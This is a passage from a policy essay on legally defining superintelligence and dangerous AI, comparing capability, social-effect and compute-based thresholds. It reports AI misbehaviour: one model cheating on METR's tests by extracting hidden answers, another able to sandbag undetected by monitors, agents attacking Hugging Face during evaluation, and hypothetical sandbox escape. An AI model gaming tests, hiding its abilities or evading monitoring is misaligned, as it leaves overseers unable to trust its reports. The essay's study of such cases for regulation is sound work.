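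The institute also published a national US poll in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure or wanted a regulated race. The 64 per cent is better evidence for his cause, though it comes from a campaigning organisation and depends on what people took "superintelligence" to mean.

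The argument from scrutiny survives these problems. The signatories wanted companies to justify a goal the companies had announced themselves. A rough shared idea of the goal is probably enough for that purpose, though it would be too imprecise to support a prosecution.

### The comparison with "environment" and "energy"

Maas argues that a term can be useful in policy without a settled definition. People disagree about what "the environment" and "energy" include, yet environmental policy and energy policy are meaningful, and governments have large bodies of law on both.

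He is right about policy, but environmental law rarely makes a duty depend on the broad word "environment". The US Clean Water Act forbids discharging a "pollutant" from a "point source" into "navigable waters" without a permit, and it defines all three terms. A point source is a confined channel such as a pipe or a ditch, so a factory manager can walk round the site and look for one. Narrower terms don't end every argument. Americans litigated for decades over which wetlands count as part of the country's waters, and the Supreme Court redrew the boundary in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), but both sides could inspect the wetlands in dispute.

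Another American law gives Maas more support. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study any major action that significantly affects the quality of the "human environment". After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, local people argued that regulators had to study how restarting the undamaged reactor would harm their mental health, because they would live in fear of another accident. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), holding that the Act concerns effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment.

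A broad word can support a legal duty if a court can narrow it. But the duty attached to "environment" was to write a study, so an agency that misjudged what the word covered lost time in court and had to expand the study. A drafter could reasonably take the same risk with "superintelligence" if the word only obliged an agency to study something.

### Human ability as a lasting measure

In 2017 New York City set up a task force on the automated systems its agencies used to make decisions. Eighteen months later the task force had done little more than try to define those systems, after one agency complained that a proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces such difficulties partly to a trade-off. Definitions that list technical functions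 are more precise than those that compare machines with people, but they adapt less well to new technology and date quickly.

His example is the OECD's definition of AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Programs that paint pictures and write stories appeared later, and a picture is arguably none of the three, so a later EU draft based on the OECD's wording had to add "content". The US Department of Defense had defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that "normally require human intelligence". That definition needed no amendment, because painting and writing are such tasks.

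It is debatable whether the OECD's wording left a gap. A language model works by predicting the next word, so a lawyer could describe any story it writes as a long series of predictions. The US federal definition still lists only the three older outputs (predictions, recommendations and decisions), yet Trump's renaming order, which borrows that definition, was plainly meant to cover chatbots.

A definition that adapts by itself can also adapt in the wrong direction. If machines do nearly all translation in ten years, translation may no longer "normally require human intelligence", and a law that uses the Pentagon's wording could stop covering translation software just as people come to depend on it.

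O'Shaughnessy suggests that a legislature adopt a broad definition of AI based on human abilities, and that an agency then write precise technical definitions and update them. He was discussing AI in general and does not promote the term "superintelligence"; another of his Carnegie commentaries is called *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. His approach works for "AI" because the term covers nearly everything the agency might want to regulate. "Superintelligence" is vague but not broad, because it sets a very high threshold. An agency with authority only over superintelligence could write excellent technical rules and still have no power over a narrow program that designs nerve agents.

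### Agreement without a shared reason

Three friends may agree to cook lentils for different reasons, one because she objects to killing animals, another because of a religious rule and the third because he is short of money. If they had to settle the ethics of eating meat first, they would not get to eat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. His paper *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in law agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more particular.

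Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, points out that people who write constitutions often agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about much else. If they had to agree on every application first, they might never have a constitution.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is an abstract agreement whose signatories differ on the specifics. In Hardin's press release, Bengio describes what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says there that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". They could all sign because the statement leaves these differences unresolved, and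 they have far more influence together than separately.

Agreement of this kind is not enough when someone has to apply the words. Americans who disagree about what free speech protects have courts to decide, but nobody has the job of deciding whether there is "broad scientific consensus" about superintelligence, or how many dissenting scientists would prevent it. If a government declared the conditions met and approved a project, Bengio and Harari might well disagree about whether it was right.

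Sunstein's 1995 account offers better guidance for an actual rule, and it makes the contested word unnecessary. Someone who fears that AI will overthrow humanity and someone who cares only about ordinary computer crime could both support a law requiring companies to report any agent that escapes its sandbox, even if they disagreed about whether the agent was AGI.

### Precise rules and open standards

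A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Lawmakers decide what the rule requires before anyone drives, while a judge decides afterwards what the standard required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to write because someone has to work out the right limit in advance, while a standard usually costs more to follow and enforce because drivers and judges have to work it out each time.

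Suppose that a precise test for dangerous models would cost £10 million more to write than a vague phrase, but that each case under the vague phrase would cost £500,000 more in lawyers and expert witnesses. The precise test would be cheaper overall if there were more than 20 cases. Speeding is so common that a numerical limit is clearly worth writing. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so there may be few cases, and each new model may differ from the last in ways a drafter could not foresee. On cost alone, this is a good argument for the vague phrase.

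The argument is weaker for "AGI", which makes a poor standard. "Excessive speed" contains the reason for the law, so a judge applying it can ask what speed was dangerous on that road in that weather. "AGI" describes what a system is like but leaves out what anyone was afraid of, so a judge can't apply it in the same way. The equivalent of "excessive speed" would be something like "a model that poses an unreasonable risk to the public". That phrase is at least as vague as "AGI", but a judge would know from it what to look for.

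Defenders of vague terms sometimes add that precise definitions are bound to cover too much or too little. Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, for example by setting different speed limits for rain, lorries and the street outside a school. A single fixed test for AGI would probably be crude, but that is as much a reason to write a more detailed rule as to prefer a standard.

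An open standard such as "unreasonable risk" stops being suitable when irreversible harm comes before anyone judges how the standard applies. Licensing helps, because a regulator can decide what the standard means for a particular model before the company releases it. Licensing before release would not have helped Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. Open standards are also harder to defend when the penalty is prison, because vagueness matters more in criminal law.

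### Naming a concern and assigning a duty

A definition in a statute can clarify what the legislature was trying to do, and it can give particular people rights or obligations. Maas calls these functions communicative and performative. "Superintelligence" is well suited to the communicative function. When it appears in a petition, a speech or the title of a bill, people understand roughly what the speaker is worried about and can join in without agreeing on the details. In a clause that forbids or requires something, the word has to be precise enough for an engineer to know whether she may continue her work.

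A legislature could keep the functions separate by passing a Superintelligence Act that uses the word in its title and statement of purpose, but uses checkable terms in the clauses that assign duties. The word would still have some legal effect, because judges may consult either when a clause is unclear. The drafters would therefore have to state what they meant by "superintelligence", even if no duty depended on it.

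## Do definitions by dangerous capability or social effect work better?

A clause can assign duties without words like "superintelligence" by naming a dangerous capability or a social effect of AI. One law might cover any model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and another might take effect when AI has put a certain share of office workers out of a job. Definitions by dangerous capability, which several AI companies already use in their own safety rules, are a better basis for safety duties than form-based definitions, although the tests behind them are less reliable than they appear. Definitions by social effect suit research and long-range planning, but they would trigger most safety duties too late.

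### From a threat to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rules for dangerous models, builds its definitions in five steps. For cyberattacks they run roughly as follows:

1. **Threat:** criminals, or a model acting against its instructions, carry out more attacks than defenders can handle.
2. **Ability:** to make that possible, a model would have to automate the work that now limits the number of attacks.
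3. **Test:** evaluators give the model hacking tasks.
4. **Threshold:** the company decides what it would take to count as having the ability.
5. **Duty:** a model that reaches the threshold needs particular safeguards.

The framework has two thresholds for hacking.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks on large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Protect the model from theft, prevent misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before wide use inside the company |
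| Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal | Stop developing the model until the company has specified strict enough safeguards |

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacker must break into a program to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one in August 2025, and a later model scored 76 per cent on it in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

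OpenAI first treated a model that way in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. The company reviewed past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing this consistently. It tested the first with professional capture-the-flag problems, the second with attacks on a simulated computer network, and the third with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

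GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI still did not claim that the model had the ability in question, because the tests were easier than real hacking. For instance, nobody was defending the simulated network, and it contained less of the clutter that slows down intruders in real ones. OpenAI called its pass marks "canary thresholds", meaning that a model that passes may be dangerous, while one that fails probably isn't.

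GPT-5.2-Codex, the model before GPT-5.3-Codex, had fallen short of High because it was not consistent enough. Yet the two models scored 87 and 90 per cent on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, so this difference may not have decided the classification. Still, any threshold will separate some models that are almost the same. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, describes the High classification as a conservative posture and reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in one of Irregular's hacking tests.

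The evidence about GPT-6 Astra was much stronger. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. By 1 September it had reached a conclusion. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. In case Astra had seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws first made public between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two other flaws, which nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

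These results nearly match the wording of the threshold, though someone still had to judge whether they amounted to "many" critical systems. OpenAI then decided that its new safeguards were good enough and released Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the result and approved its own safeguards. Its rules also allow it to relax those safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These are weaknesses of company rules rather than of capability-based definitions. A law could have someone else judge the results, and it would bind the rival too.

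### Helping people to make weapons

OpenAI's cyber levels depend largely on what a model can do without people, while Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model meets the lower threshold, CB-1, if it significantly helps people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

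CB-1 addresses the danger that many more people could make known weapons, while CB-2 addresses the danger that a few experts might make a novel weapon against which nobody has prepared a defence. A model could cross CB-1 by teaching people patiently, without producing an original idea, but crossing CB-2 requires something more like scientific talent.

A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is also harder to test than its ability to hack. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer system, but they can't ask volunteers to try making a biological weapon, so companies rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory work. In its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI found that all the models it compared did worse than the median expert at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, but better than the median expert on a set of questions about virology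 experiments. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for biology, as it had earlier models.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying the change would "better track the threat model of concern", and regards the revision as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old description centred on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

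A model might help a team of ten competent biologists develop a new pathogen in one year instead of three, by planning experiments and spotting mistakes, yet be unable to replace the best virologist in the world. Such a model would probably have met the old description but not the new one. The change may be a good one, since almost any useful scientific tool helps a team of experts. But a developer that can reword a threshold can also change, even unintentionally, which of its models have to meet the strictest duties. gentic.news reports that Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and that it took protective measures for both kinds of weapon regardless.

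### Questions a drafter can leave open

The main advantage of a capability-based definition is that people can apply it without agreeing on whether a system is AGI. OpenAI, for example, could decide that Astra was Critical while people were still arguing about whether it was AGI. The definition also covers the nerve-agent program that Bostrom's definition leaves out, and the system that beats experts in only 12 fields out of 100, if one of them is breaking into networks. The evaluator asks the same question whether the system is a language model, a simulated brain or a collection of Drexler's services.

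Definitions by dangerous capability still compare AI with people, whether novices, experts or defenders. But each comparison is with one kind of person at one kind of task, and that person is chosen because of the threat. The British Sobel bill takes a similar approach. It calls its target "superintelligence" but defines it by the ability to defeat the authorities.

Starting from a threat also helps evaluators choose a harness, a choice that made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's framework is meant to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so evaluators are supposed to use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. A developer would not change the result by adding an approval button to make an agent look less autonomous.

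*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes a fixed capability threshold from a relative one, which covers models that come close to or exceed the best existing ones. It warns that a relative threshold can fail to cover models behind the frontier. If a law had covered only the most capable hacking models, it might have stopped covering GPT-5.3-Codex when Astra appeared, even though GPT-5.3-Codex was as good at hacking as before. OpenAI's thresholds don't change when better models appear. For biology, they compare a model's help with the tools people had in 2021, so a model can't fall below the threshold just because people have become used to chatbots.

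Definitions by capability can still contain assumptions about form. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". An evaluator applying that phrase must ask which scientists the agent has to beat, and at which parts of their work.

### Eleven hours or 270?

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, could complete. METR uses a "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

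Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others its trial submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use. METR (2026) worked out the result in three ways.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
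| Not at all: it discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR threw out the attempts that involved cheating, which left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

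If a law required a licence for every model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would need one under two of the three methods. Which method is right depends on the law's purpose, and no further fact about Sol would settle it. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could replace a programmer should count stealing the answer as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can write the program. But getting hold of hidden source code is a kind of hacking, so if the law is about cyberattacks, they should count the theft as a success.

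METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in what models can do. That was reasonable, but a trend is least helpful for judging a model that departs from it, and catching such models is the most important use of a threshold. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on secret information. It also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

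### What a failed test proves

A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has proven it has that ability. Failure is less conclusive, because the evaluator may have given the model poor tools or stopped too early. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, since outsiders may later find better ways to use it.

For example, GPT-5.2 refused or sidestepped 30 per cent of the questions in one biology test, which made it look less knowledgeable than it probably was. OpenAI now counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This errs on the side of caution, because the model would have answered some of those questions wrongly.

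A model might also do badly on purpose. It would have to recognise the test, and METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could hold back when testers told it to, without the monitoring systems detecting it. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can underperform undetected, not that it tends to. But low scores will become less reassuring as models get better at hiding what they can do.

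### "Cannot rule out"

When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman posted that it was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported this alongside the company's statement that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The system card states more carefully that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the High level.

This is often a sensible basis for taking precautions. If safeguards cost £10 million and would prevent an attack costing £1 billion, they are worth having even if the chance of the attack is only 2 per cent. gentic.news notes that Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that it had reached the relevant threshold.

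A standard of "not ruled out" would be difficult to put in a statute. No test can completely rule out a hidden ability, so a strict official could apply the standard to almost any strong model. If the regulator instead had to prove that a model has the ability, dangerous models could escape regulation because the tests were poor. gentic.news argues that this already happens with CB-2, because gaps in measurement make a verdict of "not crossed" more likely.

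The companies may also become less candid if legislation attaches obligations to what they disclose. OpenAI could say "cannot rule out" in February at little legal risk. If the same words obliged it to apply for a licence, its lawyers would want to review them first.

One remedy, which gentic.news also suggests, is to add intermediate warning levels. A law could attach a modest duty to a canary threshold, such as letting an independent body run harder tests, and restrict release only on stronger evidence. It would also have to specify who must prove what, and how convincingly. A model like GPT-5.3-Codex would then get a closer look while the evidence was still inconclusive.

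### Dangers that are not on the list

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and the company must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not have been able to cause the harm in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair. In 2025 only three areas met all five conditions: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

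OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying that it does not fit these conditions and that much of the problem needs a response from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response does not relieve the company of responsibility. He pointed out that OpenAI had earlier described the Critical level for persuasion as content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act. A model that could produce such content could presumably talk an engineer into switching off a safety system, so the route to severe harm doesn't seem far-fetched. However, the conditions do keep the list short enough for a company to take every item seriously.

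A definition can list a danger and still describe it incompletely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague. It also objects that the threshold depends on "automating" attacks, because a model might make human hackers vastly more effective long before it could replace them. The post said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

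Drafting a list of dangerous capabilities therefore also requires a forecast of which abilities will matter, just as regulating "superintelligence" requires a forecast of what kind of system will matter. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the abilities that drafters fail to predict "unknown unknowns" and says all risk regulation has this problem. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for such risks. Leaving an ability off a list does less damage than wrongly predicting the form AI will take, because the other items still apply and the drafters can add the missing one. They could also include a general clause covering any other ability that could do comparable harm, but that would bring back much of the vagueness the list was meant to remove.

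Capability thresholds can also leave a gap during testing. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a hacking evaluation, the kind of test used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High since February. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. A law that defines danger by capability should therefore include some duties that apply during testing, before anyone knows the result.

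### AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed defining "transformative AI" as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition does not require a list of abilities, and it leaves open how the AI works and whether it is one system or many.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2022) thought the term needed several levels. They call AI "narrowly transformative" if it changes one area of life in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is "transformative" if the change reaches most important parts of society, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" only if the change is on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that revolutionised only warfare would therefore count as narrowly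 transformative, though it would not meet Karnofsky's definition.

These definitions suit people who study the long run, because the historical comparison lets them ask how quickly earlier technologies spread, who lost work and how governments responded.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is inexact because it could refer to the rate of growth or to its acceleration. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was below 3 per cent a year, which is quite ordinary now, though it had been slower still before. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers often turn "transformative" into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. No country has ever seen an acceleration like that, which would take an economy from 2 per cent growth a year to 20 per cent and double its size in less than four years instead of about 35.

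### Why effects make a late trigger

Sarma and colleagues cite research which found that electricity raised productivity in American factories two to four decades after firms began to adopt it. If a legislature had passed safety rules for wiring that took effect only once electricity had transformed manufacturing, badly wired buildings would have been catching fire for a generation before the rules applied. AI may spread much faster, but even a two-year delay is too long for a rule about releasing a model that can attack hospitals.

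OpenAI's framework contains a small example of the same problem. It has two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement. The first is the superhuman research scientist, and the second is what the company calls a lagging indicator. For the second, the model has to cause a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before this second sign was met, so OpenAI was wise not to rely on it alone.

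A drafter could try to avoid the delay of waiting for social effects by covering AI that *could* transform society. An official would then have to predict those effects, which means judging the model by its abilities.

Effects are also hard to attribute to one system. Suppose three companies sell models to law firms, and the number of paralegals falls by 40 per cent. Each company can say that the jobs would have gone anyway, because its customers would have bought a rival's model. All three may be right, even though the three models together caused the loss. Interest rates and the firms that built legal software on top of the models may also have contributed. A duty on "the developer of a transformative system" would then apply to nobody.

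This matters much less when the duty falls on the government. A law could fund retraining whenever employment in an occupation drops by 15 per cent in two years, whatever the cause. Nobody would have to define AI, and statistics offices already collect the figures. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that safety and security measures should depend on what models can do, whereas policies on jobs and education can wait for changes in the economy.

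### The two approaches against Schuett's criteria

The following result for a duty on developers comes from applying Schuett's six criteria for a legal definition and Maas's requirement that developers know in advance whether a rule will apply.

| Criterion | Dangerous capability | Social effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fairly good, but "cannot rule out" brings in some harmless models | Poor, because harmless systems contribute to the same change |
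| Not under-inclusive | Fair: misses unlisted dangers and abilities that tests fail to draw out | Poor: misses a dangerous system that few people use |
| Precise | Good for a named test, weaker for phrases like "reasonably hardened" | Poor, unless the law names a statistic |
| Understandable | Good for the threat, though the tests need specialists | Good in outline |
| Practicable | Only with expert evaluators and access to the model | Poor, because nobody can assign the effect to one developer |
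| Flexible | Good across designs, but the list and the tests need updating | Very good |
| Known in advance | Partly: developers can forecast, then test before release | No |

The capability approach does better on most of these, but it could still prove impractical. To judge Astra, OpenAI needed new tests that the model could not have memorised, and experts who could tell whether an attack on an operating system was real. A start-up that adapts someone else's model to answer questions about gardening can't do that, and there would be no point in asking it to. OpenAI's framework applies only to models with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. A regulator would need an easy way to identify those models before anyone had tested them.

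## Do definitions by computing power, developer size or conduct work better?

Regulators need a quick way to find the few AI models worth testing for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers have mostly looked at the computing power used to train a model, often together with the size of the company that trained it. Both are fairly easy to check, but neither measures danger well, so they are better for deciding whom to examine than what to forbid. A third approach is to regulate conduct, which requires no definition of AI. This works well when a court can remedy the harm afterwards, but much less well when the harm has to be prevented.

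### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. People often confuse this total with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs *per second*, but the two are as different as the distance a car has travelled and how fast it is going. Eichen's *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, for example, describes South Korea's threshold as a speed, although it is a total.

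Engineers can estimate the total for a typical language model before training starts. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and about 16.7 trillion tokens would need

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.67 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

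If a company had 20,000 chips that each did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the training would take about 72 days.

Lawmakers adopted training compute as a measure because early research found that models trained with more of it tended to be more capable. They set different thresholds, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP falls under some laws but not others.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Does it cover the model? |
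|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup>, plus two other criteria | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill (temporary pause) | At least 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes, if Congress passed it |

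In the EU, the developer would have to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuaded the European Commission that the presumption was wrong. In California, the same model would not be a "frontier model". SB 53, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains the model further by rewarding good results. If the developer used another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on this, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the law would cover the model too.

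These laws still rely partly on form-based definitions. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The EU's stricter duties apply only to general-purpose AI models. If a company trained a program solely on chemistry data to design nerve agents, the program would probably fall outside both sets of rules, however much computing power the training used.

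### Export limits on fast computers

The US government has regulated by computing power before. In the 1990s it restricted the export of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, so the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats this as a case of governance misspecification, because the limit became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries. The limit may even have damaged national security by holding back the American computer industry.

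If the speed of a typical computer doubles every two years, it increases 32-fold in ten years. A limit that covered only specialised machines at the start of the decade would cover many ordinary ones by the end. The law would then burden companies that sold office computers, while a determined buyer could get around it by connecting several slower machines, each below the limit.

AI laws could develop the same problem. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warns of "scope creep", because better computing technology and more investment will push more developers over a fixed threshold. This will probably happen more slowly than it did with computers, since training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP still costs far more than buying a fast computer did. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety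 rules, first in world* reported that South Korea's threshold would apply to very few models.

### What training compute leaves out

A fixed threshold can also cover too little, because developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the typical doubling time for this efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP 16 months earlier. After about four and a half years, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be enough. California's threshold could therefore come to cover many models that nobody worries about and still miss new ones as capable as those it was written for.

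Compute also matters after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a certain network on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once, with no change in its training compute. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 likewise came from a single model.

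*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is a handbook on legal definitions of AI from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. The handbook says it is unclear whether SB 53 takes account of the compute used to run a model. It also points out that the law's definition may miss groups of small models that are more capable together than separately. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents is a reminder that the number of agents matters, whatever the training compute of the model behind them.

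Another difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can be nearly as good as the teacher with a fraction of the compute. If the teacher took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the student 10<sup>25</sup>, only the teacher is a frontier model under California's law. The legal writer Justin Curl argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) that developers could use this to get round the law. But a company that trained the teacher would still be a frontier developer, so it would escape only the duties attached to releasing the student. A different company that trains its own student on the teacher's answers could avoid far more of the law, because it may never have trained a frontier model.

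Counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total would close this gap, but the second company may not know the figure. Curl describes the same problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The holiday-rental company Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has not disclosed how much compute it used to train them. If Airbnb fine-tunes a Qwen model for customer service, and the original training counts towards Airbnb's total, Airbnb might be a frontier developer without knowing it. If the original training doesn't count, the law might not cover a company that adapts a powerful open-weight model for a more dangerous purpose.

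### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute thresholds depends on what lawmakers want them to do. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training whether a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result.

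Compute does well by these standards. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, but it can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists. The calculation takes a few minutes and requires no experts in biology or hacking. Outsiders can often make a rough estimate from the number of chips and the length of the training, though Alibaba's silence about Qwen shows that they can't always.

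Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI regulation researchers, argued in 2024 that governments should use training compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, but not as the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and a proper safety test costs £1 million. Testing all of them would cost £1 billion, but if only 20 are above a compute threshold, testing those would cost £20 million. If half of the 20 turn out to be harmless, the unnecessary tests will have cost £10 million and caused some delay. That is acceptable when crossing the threshold only leads to a test, but crossing it would be a poor reason to ban the ten harmless models.

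SB 53 already uses its compute threshold somewhat like a filter, to determine which companies must look for dangerous capabilities. A large developer above the compute threshold has to publish its own capability thresholds and explain how it tests for them.

The filter's main weakness is that it can let dangerous models through untested. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by using different thresholds for different dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, generally used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for its reporting rules, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Lawmakers can also let a regulator apply the rules to a model below the threshold when there is evidence that it is dangerous, as the EU does.

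### Companies instead of models

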